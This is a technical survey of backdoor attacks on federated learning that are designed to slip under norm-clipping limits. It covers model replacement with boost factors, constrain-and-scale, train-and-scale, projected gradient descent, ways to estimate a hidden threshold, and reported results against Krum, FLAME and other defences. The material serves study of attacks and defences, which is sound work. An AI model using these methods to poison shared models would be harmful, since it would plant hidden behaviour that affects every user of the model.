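# Backdoor updates built to stay under the clipping threshold in federated learning

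## What does clipping do to a client's update?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the devices or institutions holding it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model back to a central server, which coordinates the training. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit-risk models among the applications of federated learning.

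The arrangement keeps the data private but leaves the server with little control over the updates it receives. Whoever controls a client can train it on anything or edit the result by hand. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. One countermeasure that takes little computation is clipping, which caps the length of every update. In the attacks covered here, the attacker knows the cap and prepares an update that already stays within it.

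### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard procedure and named it federated averaging. A neural network is, for this purpose, a long list of numbers (one of their digit-recognition networks has 1,663,370 of them), so the global model in round t is a vector, w_t. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them w_t. Each client makes a few passes over its own data, adjusting the model in small steps that reduce its errors, and ends up with a slightly different model. The difference between that model and w_t is the client's update, u. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model:

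w_{t+1} = w_t + (η/n) · (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n)

Here n is the number of clients in the round and η is the server's learning rate. With η = 1, the new global model is the average of the clients' models. With a smaller η, the server moves the global model only part of the way toward that average. The formula gives every client equal weight, whereas the original algorithm weights clients by how many training examples they hold.

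### Backdoors, with and without a trigger

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) illustrates both kinds of backdoor with green cars. In the first kind, the attacker adds a small visual mark, called a trigger, to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. Anyone can then make the model label a picture of a green car as a bird by adding the trigger to it. In the second kind, the model labels all green cars as birds without any change to the picture. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) call this a semantic backdoor in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They also built semantic backdoors for text, such as one that makes a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

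Experimenters report the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs on which the global model gives the attacker's chosen output. Some papers call this backdoor accuracy. Experimenters also report main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged main-task accuracy, since a visible drop in accuracy would reveal the attack.

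Success rates need some care to interpret. Bagdasaryan and colleagues computed the rate for their car backdoors on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out pictures. In their test of a pixel-pattern trigger, a failed attack still scored 10%, because a tenth of the pictures really were birds.

### Model replacement

If an attacker trains a backdoored model w* and sends the plain difference w* − w_t, the update has little effect because the server divides it by n. With 30 clients and η = 1, the global model moves a thirtieth of the way towards w*, and honest updates in later rounds pull it back. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this plain data poisoning as their baseline, and it failed to introduce the backdoor when the attacker had only one round.

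Their remedy was to multiply the difference by a boost factor β before sending it. The next global model is then

w_{t+1} = w_t + (η/n) · β(w* − w_t) + (η/n) · (sum of the honest updates)

If β = n/η, the boost cancels the averaging exactly. The first two terms collapse to w*, which leaves

w_{t+1} = w* + (η/n) · (sum of the honest updates)

Late in training the honest updates are small and mostly cancel each other, so the new global model is close to w*, and one client has in effect replaced the model. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) points out that this relies on a model near convergence and an attacker with near-perfect knowledge of quantities such as the number of clients. The knowledge requirement can be relaxed. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who does not know n and η can raise β from round to round and watch the success rate, which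 is still good with a boost somewhat below n/η.

Differences in notation can mislead readers comparing papers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use n for all participants, including those not chosen in a round, and divide by that. In their image experiment, 10 of 100 participants took part in each round, η was 1, and the boost was 100, not the 10 a reader would expect from the formula above. Their η = 1 corresponds to a server rate of 0.1 in that formula, which gives 10/0.1 = 100. With this boost, a single attacker in a single round immediately raised the success rate to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy. The success rate then declined gradually as honest training continued.

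### The clipping rule and what it guarantees

A boosted update is long. Its norm, meaning its ordinary Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), is β times the distance from w_t to w*. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested the obvious response. The server fixes a threshold M and replaces each update u by

u / max(1, ‖u‖/M)

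If ‖u‖ is at most M, the denominator is 1 and nothing happens. If u is longer, the server divides it by ‖u‖/M, which leaves a vector of length exactly M. Either way the result has length at most M. Averaging then multiplies it by η/n, so one client's contribution to the new global model has length at most

ηM/n

This limit holds for every possible update. It requires no assumption about the client's data or about how the attacker trained.

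The experiments of Sun and colleagues on handwritten digits used n = 30, η = 1 and M = 3. The full boost is then 30, so if w* lies at distance 2.0 from the current model, the attacker sends an update of norm 60. Without clipping, the server divides this update by 30 and the global model moves by 2.0, all the way to w*. With clipping, the server first shortens the update to norm 3, and the model moves by 0.1.

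In those experiments, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2 in most rounds. An honest update of norm 2 moves the model by about 0.067. After clipping, the attacker can no longer outweigh all the other clients, but it still has one and a half times the influence of a client with an update of that size.

Dividing the clipping threshold M by the boost factor β = n/η gives ηM/n, which is the farthest that one client can move the model in a round. It is also the farthest the attacker's target model w* can be from the current model if a fully boosted update is to avoid clipping. Sun and colleagues convert their thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 in this way to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33, which they describe as limits on the malicious update before boosting. Their printed clipping formula omits the factor η/n, but these figures include it.

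The clipping rule is older than its use against backdoors. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, wrote it as u · min(1, S/‖u‖), which is the same function with S for M. They clipped updates to limit how much one person's typing could alter a language model, then added random noise for privacy. *DP-LAC* (2026) still describes clipping followed by noise as the core of the standard private algorithm. The 2017 paper also notes that clipping biases the average, so ideally the threshold would exceed the norms of nearly all the updates. Raising the threshold for this reason gives the attacker more room, because ηM/n grows in proportion to M.

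The private algorithm also caps the number of examples that count towards a client's weight. This cap matters when the server weights clients by the amount of data they hold, because the limit for client k then becomes ηM times that client's share of the round's data. A client with 20% of the data could move the model by 0.6 in the example above, six times the equal-weight figure. Without some such cap, M alone does not determine one client's influence, especially if clients report their own dataset sizes and the server does not verify them.

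### Length without direction

Clipping multiplies the whole update by one positive number, so the update points exactly where it pointed before. For a boosted update the result is

M · (w* − w_t) / ‖w* − w_t‖

The boost factor β no longer appears in the expression, so once the update exceeds M, a larger β does not help the attacker. The global model still moves straight towards w*, covering 5% of the distance in the worked example. How much of the backdoor works at that point has to be measured experimentally, because a network's behaviour does not change in proportion to the distance its parameters move.

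Experiments suggest that clipping can stop a one-round takeover. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) gave an attacker one client in one round, after the model had already reached high accuracy. On handwritten digits, with 30 of 3,383 clients in each round, the attacker multiplied its update by 30. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40 of 100 clients in each round, it multiplied its update by 100. Both attacks worked without a threshold. Thresholds of 4.0 for the digits and 5.0 for CIFAR-10 stopped them, including three versions that the attacker had adapted to the limit.

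Clipping depends only on an update's length, so it doesn't separate harmful short updates from harmless ones. An update of norm 2 that teaches the model to misread green cars passes through the server unchanged, just like an update of norm 2 that improves its reading of handwriting. Clipping each layer separately, as McMahan and colleagues did for private language models, can change the update's direction somewhat because it scales the layers by different factors, but those factors also depend only on lengths. An attacker can therefore use constrain-and-scale training or projected gradient descent to find a backdoored model that is already close to w_t, instead of boosting a distant w*.

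### Rejecting long updates instead

A server could instead discard every update longer than M. This rule is stricter against a careless attacker, because it would remove the boosted update of norm 60 entirely, whereas clipping lets through a version of norm 3. Sun and colleagues nonetheless treat the two rules as equivalent, because they assume that the attacker knows M and so never sends an update longer than that. Neither rule alters such an update, and its largest possible effect under both is ηM/n.

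Assuming that the attacker knows the threshold M is generous to the attacker, as the paper acknowledges, and a server could instead choose M at random. The assumption is still sensible for judging a defence, because a threshold that works only while secret fails as soon as somebody guesses it. Under clipping, an attacker also gains little from knowing M, since the server scales down any update whose norm exceeds it.

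The two rules differ for honest clients, because rejection discards an update longer than the threshold M, while clipping keeps a shortened version of it. This difference disappears if honest clients also know M and clip their own updates before sending them, as Lycklama and colleagues assume.

### Why norm limits suit secure aggregation

Updates can leak private data, so many designs hide them from the server with a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) uses the fact that the server needs only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If one client holds 5, another holds 7 and their mask is 40, they send 45 and −33, which the server adds to get the correct total, 12. The real protocol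 masks whole vectors, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number so that each masked update looks uniformly random. It can also remove the masks left over when clients drop out. *DisAgg* (2026) presents the same cancelling masks as the basis of the canonical protocols.

Because clients mask their updates, the server cannot see the length or direction of any single update, or trace a suspicious total to a sender. This rules out most direct inspection, including defences that take the median of each coordinate or search for outliers among the updates, since these need the individual values. A norm limit applies to each update separately, so a client can clip its update before masking it. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses this order. A malicious client has reason to skip the clipping, so the server needs a cryptographic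 proof that the hidden update obeys the limit.

Norm limits also take little computation and can preserve accuracy. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, averaging with a norm limit reached 86.6% accuracy, the same as plain averaging. The coordinate-wise median reached 84.2%, and Krum, which keeps a single update from each round, reached 46.9%. The computation Krum needs also grows with the square of the number of clients in the round.

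### How often the attacker takes part

The limit ηM/n applies to one client in one round, so an attacker's total influence depends on how often the server selects a compromised client. Sun and colleagues compare two models of this. In random sampling, the attacker controls a fixed share of all clients and the server draws each round's participants at random without replacement, so the number of attackers in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution. In fixed-frequency attacks, one attacker appears every f rounds. They set f so that the average number of attackers per round is the same in both models. With 30 clients per round, a malicious fraction of 3.3% corresponds to one attacker in every round, and 0.33% to one attacker every ten rounds.

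Random sampling and fixed-frequency attacks have the same average number of attackers per round but spread them differently across rounds. With 3.3% of clients compromised, random sampling leaves more than a third of rounds with no attacker, while about a quarter have two or more, whose clipping limits add up. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the fixed-frequency attacker did slightly better, and they used that model for most of their results, partly because it makes the effect of each attack easier to see. Both models remain in use. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests one compromised client out of 200 that appears every ten rounds and, separately, a fixed pool of compromised clients.

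Fixing how often attackers appear can make an attack seem to need fewer malicious clients than it does. If a few hospitals or banks all take part in every round, one bad client is enough to put an attacker in each round. Phones are sampled from a much larger population. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a server sampling a few thousand devices from hundreds of millions is unlikely to pick the same one twice. Shejwalkar and colleagues put Gboard's installations at about a billion. To average one attacker in every random draw of 30 from that population, somebody would have to control about 33 million phones.

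## How does constrain-and-scale training keep a backdoor under a norm limit?

To replace the global model in a single round despite clipping, an attacker needs a backdoored model w* within ηM/n of w_t. Constrain-and-scale, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues published together with model replacement, trains such a model by adding a penalty that grows as the model departs from what the server treats as normal. The attacker then boosts the difference between w* and w_t, as in plain model replacement.

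Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed constrain-and-scale to evade anomaly detectors rather than clipping. These detectors examine each submitted model and discard the unusual ones, and the attacker is assumed to know how they work. Such a detector has to be lenient, because honest clients with unusual data also send unusual models. In one test, they ran 100 more rounds on an image classifier that was already 91% accurate. During those rounds, 28 of the 100 honest participants submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. A norm limit corresponds to a very simple detector that measures only the distance from the global model.

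### The training procedure

The attacker starts from w_t, as an honest client would, and trains on batches that mix clean and backdoored examples. In the image experiments, each batch of 64 pictures contained 20 backdoored ones. The mixture helps the model learn the backdoor without losing accuracy on the main task. On each batch, the attacker takes a step that reduces the combined loss

L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

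L_class is the ordinary classification loss. Since the batch contains both main-task and backdoor examples, this loss is low only when the model performs well on both. L_ano measures how abnormal the model would look to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues allow it to be a distance between two sets of weights or something more elaborate.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the evasion penalty disappears, and smaller values put more emphasis on evasion. Papers differ in which term α multiplies. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loss but puts α on the evasion term, so larger values there put more emphasis on evasion.

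Before each pass over the data, the attacker measures the loss on the backdoor examples and stops training once it falls below a preset level. The attacker also uses a lower learning rate than the honest clients, which helps keep the model near w_t. Finally, the attacker multiplies w* − w_t by the boost factor β and sends the result.

### When the penalty is distance

Suppose L_ano is ‖w − w_t‖, the distance between the model in training and the global model. It is zero at the start, so the first steps of training must increase it. A step of length 0.01 directly away from w_t adds 0.01 · (1 − α) to the combined loss. With α = 0.9 this is 0.001, so the step reduces the combined loss only if it lowers L_class by more than 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011. With α = 0.5, it has to lower L_class by more than 0.01. Training settles where no small step lowers the classification loss enough to offset the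 penalty for extra distance. A large network can usually store the same backdoor in many different parameter values, and the penalty favours values close to w_t.

This loss does not include the threshold M. The weight α controls how strongly the loss penalizes distance, but the resulting distance also depends on the network, the data and the backdoor. Early stopping does not enforce a limit either, because the attacker checks only the backdoor loss. The penalty therefore encourages a small norm without guaranteeing one, whereas projected gradient descent imposes a hard limit during training. An attacker who relies on the penalty may have to try several values of α.

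The penalty applies to the model before the boost, but the server receives the boosted update. If the threshold is 10 and the boost is 30, a model that ends training at distance 9 from w_t would produce a boosted update with norm 270, which is over the threshold. To stay within the limit, the attacker needs a model within 10/30, or about 0.33, of w_t.

### Train-and-scale

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also describe a simpler variant for detectors that look only at the magnitude of the weights. In train-and-scale, the attacker trains the backdoored model to convergence without any penalty, then picks the largest boost that the limit allows:

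β = M / ‖w* − w_t‖

The attacker multiplies the update X − G by S/‖X − G‖, where S is the norm limit, X the backdoored model and G the global model. The scaled update has norm exactly S, so it always passes, but the boost may be too small to move the global model all the way to X.

Take a round with n = 30, η = 1 and a norm limit of M = 10, in which full model replacement needs a boost of 30. If training without the penalty produces a backdoored model at distance 2 from the global model, the attacker can multiply the difference by only 5 before reaching the limit. The server divides this update by 30, so the global model moves 0.33, a sixth of the way to the backdoored model. If training with the penalty produces a backdoored model at distance 0.33, the attacker can apply the full boost of 30. The update has norm 9.9, and the global model moves the whole distance.

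Both attackers move the global model by 0.33, the most the threshold permits. The attacker who trains with the penalty moves it all the way to a fully trained backdoored model. The other moves it only partway along a straight line towards one, to weights that training did not produce, so the backdoor may or may not work.

An attacker can also combine the two methods. If penalised training ends at distance 0.5, the full boost would give an update of norm 15, and a server that rejects long updates would discard it. The attacker can instead lower the boost to 20, which gives an update of norm 10 and moves the global model two thirds of the distance.

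Train-and-scale helps the attacker against servers that reject updates over the norm limit, but not against servers that clip them, because clipping a fully boosted update produces the same vector that train-and-scale would send. Penalised training can help in both cases because it changes the model the attacker aims for.

Several compromised clients can split the backdoor update among themselves. If z of them each send an update of norm M in the same direction, they move the global model by zηM/n. In the example, six attackers among the 30 clients would move the model the full distance of 2 without any penalty in training.

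A server that rejects updates over a norm limit might keep the limit secret, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate it. An attacker with several compromised clients can sacrifice one by having it send longer and longer updates until the server bans it. Or the attacker can train several ordinary models and look at the spread of their norms. The server has to accept most honest updates, so its limit probably lies near the top of that range. For the word predictor, only the top 5% of honest updates exceeded an estimate of this kind.

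Despite the arithmetic in the example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that train-and-scale works better than constrain-and-scale against simple weight-based detectors. They attribute this to unconstrained training, which increases the weights that matter most to the backdoor, so the attack depends less on the boost. This is possible, since a sixth of a strong backdoor might have more effect than all of a weak one.

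The plotted comparison of constrain-and-scale and train-and-scale, though, uses a different detector, which measures the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between each submitted model and the global model. The attacker used one minus that similarity as L_ano. Constrain-and-scale reached higher backdoor accuracy than train-and-scale while keeping the submitted model similar to the global one.

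### The original experiments

The main experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues used plain averaging with no limit on norms. They therefore measure how well a boosted backdoor works and how long it lasts, but give little evidence about whether it could stay under a clipping threshold.

In the CIFAR-10 task described earlier, attackers trained a network of 2.7 million parameters for six passes, starting at a learning rate of 0.05 and dividing it by ten every two passes. Honest participants trained for two passes at a rate of 0.1. The word predictor used posts by 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. Attackers trained it for ten passes at an initial rate of 2, while honest participants trained for two passes at a rate of 20. The boost was 100 in both tasks.

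After the single-round takeover, the backdoors in the two tasks behaved differently. In the image task, the success rate dropped and later rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the attacker's low learning rate. The low rate produces a backdoored model close to w_t, but most models around it lack the backdoor. Honest updates soon move the global model away from the backdoored one, so staying close to w_t can make a backdoor fragile.

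The word predictor showed no such drop. Word embeddings, the numbers that represent individual words, make up 94% of its weights, and users change only the embeddings of words in their own posts. Even a fairly weak backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", kept working for more than 20 rounds.

Backdoors planted very early in a 10,000-round run disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Early in training, honest participants' updates are large and point in the same direction, so they overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor.

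Attackers who took part repeatedly needed to control few clients. In the image task, controlling 1% of participants gave the same backdoor accuracy, averaged over 100 rounds, as controlling 20% with plain data poisoning. In word prediction, controlling 0.01% of users, about eight people, gave a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed 2.5% of users to match that, according to the paper's results section, which would be about 2,080 people, although the paper's introduction gives 400.

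The norm of the update depends on the wording of the backdoor sentence. With a boost of 80, the backdoor "pasta from Astoria is delicious" required an update of norm 53.3. Changing "delicious" to the rarer "palatable" raised this to 89.5, and changing "is" to "tastes" lowered it to 26.7. Dividing these norms by 80 gives the backdoored models' distances from the global model, roughly 0.67, 1.12 and 0.33. The attacker could also plant ten sentences at once, each with at least 90% success and a loss of less than one percentage point in main-task accuracy, but every added sentence increased the norm.

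Bagdasaryan and colleagues then tested train-and-scale with updates whose norms fell within the range of honest participants' updates. On word prediction, five attackers among a round's 100 participants reached 50% backdoor accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they used one or two attackers in a round and cut the initial learning rate to 0.0001, which gave updates with ordinary norms and kept main-task accuracy high. The drop and recovery also vanished, which fits poorly with their suggestion that a low learning rate causes it. Under differentially private training, which adds noise as well as clipping updates, the attack needed about 5% of a round's 1,000 clients.

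These tests support a narrower claim than the single-attacker results. When malicious updates had norms in the same range as honest ones, the word-prediction attack needed several malicious clients in the same round and succeeded about half the time.

### A standard test for later defences

Constrain-and-scale has become a routine baseline, still used in papers published in 2026, but the name covers somewhat different attacks. Hu and colleagues describe a penalty on the distance from the previous global model. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, describe limits on both norm and direction, but elsewhere they summarise the attack as scaling-based model replacement. Success rates from different papers therefore don't all measure the same attack.

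Without a defence, the attack's success rate varies widely. *FLAME* (2021) reports 100% on Reddit word prediction and on traffic from internet-connected household devices, and 81.9% on CIFAR-10. In *FedGrad* (2023), Nguyen, Wong and colleagues compromised a quarter of all clients and reached 99.60% on handwritten digits with a boost of 100, and 79.67% on CIFAR-10 with a boost of 20. Hu and colleagues, with 20 of 200 clients in each round, report only 13.88% on CIFAR-10 and 53.23% on handwritten digits. In the same setting, plain model replacement reached 65.21% on CIFAR-10 and 95.67% on handwritten digits, so keeping the model close to w_t seems to have weakened the attack considerably.

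The weaker attack, constrain-and-scale, held up better once the server limited norms. Hu and colleagues tested weak differential privacy, which combines clipping with noise too small to give a useful privacy guarantee. On the digits, it cut the success of model replacement from 95.67% to 9.21%, but that of constrain-and-scale fell only from 53.23% to 51.45%. This would be expected if the penalised updates were already short enough for clipping to leave them almost unchanged.

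The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. The defence cut the success of model replacement from 65.21% to 19.11%, but the success of constrain-and-scale rose from 13.88% to 24.64%, and main-task accuracy fell from 87.37% to 79.34%. Small differences in these results deserve little weight because some figures differ between the paper's text and its table. For instance, the success of constrain-and-scale against Multi-Krum is 46.76% in one and 26.76% in the other.

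Staying close to the global model also helps the attacker against servers that choose among updates by distance. Krum keeps the update whose nearest neighbours are closest to it, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that honest updates scatter widely, so a model near w_t is in the densest region and Krum is likely to select it.

In *Bypassing Krum*, Subramanian and colleagues put three attackers among the ten clients in each round on CIFAR-10. Constrain-and-scale ended with a backdoor success rate of 75.99% under Krum and 99.54% under Multi-Krum, compared with 7.91% and 5.35% for uniformly scaled updates. Constrain-and-scale was unstable under Krum, with a success rate above 90% in only 24 rounds. Main-task accuracy under Krum ended at 71.31%, a drop that a server with test data would detect.

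The trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, did not stop constrain-and-scale either. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) tested it in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* with one attacker among ten clients in each round. The attack's success rate averaged 85.72% over the last 100 of 200 rounds. Their own defence, FedMAST, compares many properties of each update with those of updates from other clients and earlier rounds. It reduced the success rate to 2.63% but also rejected 16.28% of honest updates.

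Papers on other purpose-built defences report similar success against this baseline. *FLAME* reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on all three of its datasets. Nguyen and colleagues reduced it to 0.12% on digits and 4.39% on CIFAR-10 by examining the gradients of the network's last layer. Hu and colleagues reduced it to 2.16% on digits and 3.43% on CIFAR-10. FedMAST and the last two defences inspect updates individually, which secure aggregation normally prevents.

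The low figures also depend on what the attacker put into L_ano. Constrain-and-scale assumes an attacker who knows the detector and trains against it, but a baseline that penalises only distance does not train the update to hide the other features that these defences examine. Subramanian and colleagues built an attack adapted to FedMAST, and the defence held that to about 1% too. However, they based it on a different method that concentrates the backdoor in a few layers, so the result doesn't show how constrain-and-scale would fare with FedMAST's own measurements in the penalty.

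## How does projected gradient descent fit a backdoor inside the norm ball?

Constrain-and-scale penalizes distance from the global model w_t, but the attacker cannot tell in advance how far away the trained model will end up. With projected gradient descent, the attacker sets a maximum distance before training and pulls the model back whenever it goes further. Sun and colleagues used this attack to test clipping against an attacker who knows the threshold.

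### Projection onto the ball

The norm ball of radius R around w_t contains every model whose distance from w_t is at most R. To project a model w onto the ball, the attacker replaces it with the closest model in the ball:

P(w) = w_t + (w − w_t) · min(1, R/‖w − w_t‖)

A model already inside the ball stays where it is. A model outside moves straight towards w_t until it reaches the surface.

The server clips an update with the same formula, using M in place of R, but only after the attacker has finished training for the round. If clipping breaks the backdoor, the attacker can't repair it that round. An attacker who projects during training can use the next training steps, which start from the shortened model, to restore the backdoor by moving in a different direction.

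### The attack loop

Sun and colleagues assume the attacker has clean examples drawn from the same distribution as the honest clients' data, and backdoor examples such as green cars labelled as birds.

1. Start from the global model w_t.
2. Train for a few passes over the clean and backdoor examples together, with no constraint.
3. Project the result onto the ball of radius M/β around w_t.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, finishing with a projection. The result is w*.
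5. Multiply w* − w_t by the boost factor β and send it.

The radius is M/β because the attacker multiplies the update by β after training. Projection keeps ‖w* − w_t‖ at or below M/β, so the boosted update has norm at most β · M/β = M, and the server's clipping leaves it unchanged.

With M = 10 and β = 30, the radius is 0.33. If the first round of training takes the model to distance 0.8 from w_t, boosting it then would give an update of norm 24. The projection multiplies the difference from w_t by 0.33/0.8, so each parameter keeps about 42% of its change. This probably weakens the backdoor, and the attacker trains again. If the second round ends at distance 0.5, the next projection multiplies the difference by 0.67. After the last projection, the model is at distance 0.33 or less, and the boosted update has norm 10 or less.

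An attacker who misjudges β still stays under the limit as long as they use the same value for both the radius and the boost, but the error changes how far the global model moves. If the true boost factor is 30 and the attacker uses 60, the radius is 0.17 and the update again has norm 10. The server then moves the global model by 0.33, twice the distance to the model the attacker trained.

If z attackers in the same round split the boosted update evenly, as Sun and colleagues allow, the radius can grow to zM/β.

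The attacker has to project the update before boosting it. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes the attack as a projection of boosted updates, which would be a different and weaker procedure. Boosting a finished model and then projecting the result onto a ball of radius M only does what the server's clipping would do anyway.

### With and without model replacement

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of projection, alongside a "black-box" attack in which the attacker changes only the training data and otherwise follows the protocol. Their backdoors used rare inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. On CIFAR-10, the server clipped updates at norm 2.

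| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker has to know | Radius on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Training data | Nothing about the server's limit | None |
| Projection without replacement | Training data and procedure | The threshold, or a safe guess at it | 2 |
| Projection with replacement | Training data, procedure and scaling of the update | The threshold and the amount of training data held by the round's clients | 0.1 |

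Without model replacement, the attacker sends the projected update unchanged, so the radius can equal the clipping threshold. With model replacement, the attacker multiplies the projected update by the total number of training examples in the round divided by the number the attacker holds, which is the boost factor when the server weights clients by how many examples they have. The radius then has to be smaller so that the multiplied update stays within the threshold.

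Replacement does not let the attacker move the global model further. Each CIFAR-10 round had ten clients. If they had equal weight, an unboosted update of norm 2 would move the global model by 0.2, a tenth of the way to the attacker's model. With replacement, the global model would move by only 0.1, but it would reach the model that the attacker had trained to contain the backdoor. The unboosted attack therefore depends more on repetition, and in these experiments the attacker took part once every ten rounds.

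The radii for the handwritten-digit task are harder to reconcile with the threshold, which was also 2. With model replacement, the attacker used a radius of 0.3. Each round had 30 clients, so with equal weights the boosted update could reach a norm of 9, and the server would clip it. To stay under the threshold at full boost, the attacker's client would need about 15% of the round's data.

A radius equal to the clipping threshold can be too large for other defences. On CIFAR-10, updates with a radius of 2 failed to pass Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, which combines the clients' models using a geometric median. Wang and colleagues got past all three by starting with a radius of 0.5 or 1.5 and shrinking it by 0.2% every round. The honest clients' learning rate shrank at the same pace, which would tend to shorten their updates too.

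### A limit on the largest coordinate

A server can also limit the largest change to any single parameter, which is the update's L∞ norm. The permitted models then form a cube around w_t, and the attacker projects onto it by treating each parameter i separately:

P(w)_i = w_{t,i} + max(−R, min(R, w_i − w_{t,i}))

Projection onto the cube with R = 0.33 turns changes of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2 into 0.33, 0.1 and −0.2. Projection onto a Euclidean ball of the same radius would multiply all three by 0.4, giving 0.32, 0.04 and −0.08. Projection onto the cube shrinks only the large changes, so the projection itself changes the update's direction. As before, the attacker boosts the update by β, so a server limit of M on each coordinate gives the attacker a radius of M/β.

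If each parameter can change by at most B, an update that changes all d parameters can have a Euclidean length of B√d, compared with B for an update that changes only one. Lycklama and colleagues used a digit network with 44,426 weights, so a limit of 0.01 per weight allows a length of up to 2.1. That limit, and one of 0.05 for CIFAR-10, stopped projected gradient descent from planting backdoors on common inputs and did not slow the main task. The digit limit hardly affected honest updates. In one comparison, 0.87% of the weights in an honest update exceeded 0.01, against 81.8% in a malicious update that ignored the limit.

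Proving that every coordinate of a hidden update obeys the limit takes a lot of computation, so the server can check a random sample instead. An attacker can exploit this by boosting only the largest changes and cutting the rest back to the limit. On CIFAR-10, a one-round attack of this kind always succeeded when at least 10% of the weights broke the limit, but it worked less than half the time at 5% and never at 2% or below. A random sample can easily catch an attack that needs so many violations.

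### Penalty, projection and rescaling

An attacker can stay within a Euclidean norm limit M by adding a distance penalty to the loss, projecting during training, or training freely and then scaling the update down to length M. All three methods can produce an update of norm exactly M, because the attacker can raise the boost if the update is too short. They therefore move the global model equally far, so any advantage of one over another must come from the direction of the update.

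A model with only two parameters, x and y, is enough to show how the directions can differ. Let w_t be the point (0, 0), let the radius be 1, and let the attacker's loss be

(x − 3)² + 16(y − 1)²

The loss is 25 at the start and 0 at (3, 1), which is 3.16 away from the start and well outside the ball. An attacker who trains freely reaches (3, 1) and then shortens the difference from the start to length 1, which gives (0.95, 0.32) and a loss of 11.7. Projected gradient descent settles at (0.6, 0.8), which is also at distance 1 but has a loss of only 6.4. Near the start, a small change in y lowers the loss more than an equal change in x, so an attacker with a limited distance should move farther in y than in x. Free training has no such limit, so it goes to the point where both errors are zero.

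Training with the penalty can reach the same point as projection. With the weighting from constrain-and-scale, α on the classification loss and 1 − α on distance, training ends at (0.6, 0.8) if α is exactly 1/9. A larger α puts the model outside the ball, and a smaller one leaves it short of the surface. The right α also changes with the global model. Projection takes the radius as an input instead, so an attacker who knows M and β doesn't have to search for α.

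Real networks have many separate regions of low loss, so the three methods may end up in different ones, and the ranking from the example may not hold. Bagdasaryan and colleagues preferred training without a constraint and then rescaling when the server checks only the size of the weights.

In practice, attackers loosen the projection. Wang and colleagues got better results by projecting once every ten training steps than by projecting after every step. Lycklama and colleagues also got better results by letting the model go 20% beyond the permitted radius during each pass over the data and scaling it to the limit only after the last step. With M = 10 and β = 30, that means training within a radius of 0.4 instead of 0.33. This may be because frequent projection undoes progress before the optimiser has found a good direction. The loosened attack combines projection and rescaling, so a sharp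 distinction between the two is less useful.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the black-box attacker trained freely and the server's clipping shortened the update, which comes close to testing free training followed by rescaling. On CIFAR-10, this attack still planted the backdoor under clipping, which they attribute to the attacker adding part of it with each update. It generally failed against Krum and Multi-Krum, whereas projected updates with a tuned radius got through. Projection was therefore not needed to get this backdoor past the norm limit, but it helped against defenses like these, which select updates by distance.

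In *BapFL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a backdoor attack on personalised federated learning, where clients share most of the network but keep their own final layers. Of the six defences they tried, including norm clipping, only Multi-Krum was effective. Adding projected gradient descent raised the attack's success rate against Multi-Krum to 70.60%.

### Three adaptive attacks under the same bound

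If an update's direction matters, attacks that search for it in different ways should differ in success under the same norm limit. Lycklama and colleagues compared three attacks that scaled their updates to the limit: projected gradient descent; Neurotoxin, which changes only weights that honest clients rarely alter; and Anticipate, which simulates future training rounds while computing the update.

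One attacker took part in every round. The backdoors used common inputs, with sevens from 30 chosen writers labelled as ones and green cars labelled as birds. The attackers started at higher learning rates than honest clients and trained longer, making ten passes over the digits instead of five and six over CIFAR-10 instead of two.

Under a well-chosen bound, the three attacks differed by less than ten percent in backdoor accuracy. The differences grew when Lycklama and colleagues loosened the bound to 10 for the digits and 30 for CIFAR-10. They saw the same pattern when they set the threshold as a multiple of the median update norm. No attack succeeded at 1.5 times the median, but all three did at 15 times, where projected gradient descent did best on the digits and Neurotoxin did best on CIFAR-10.

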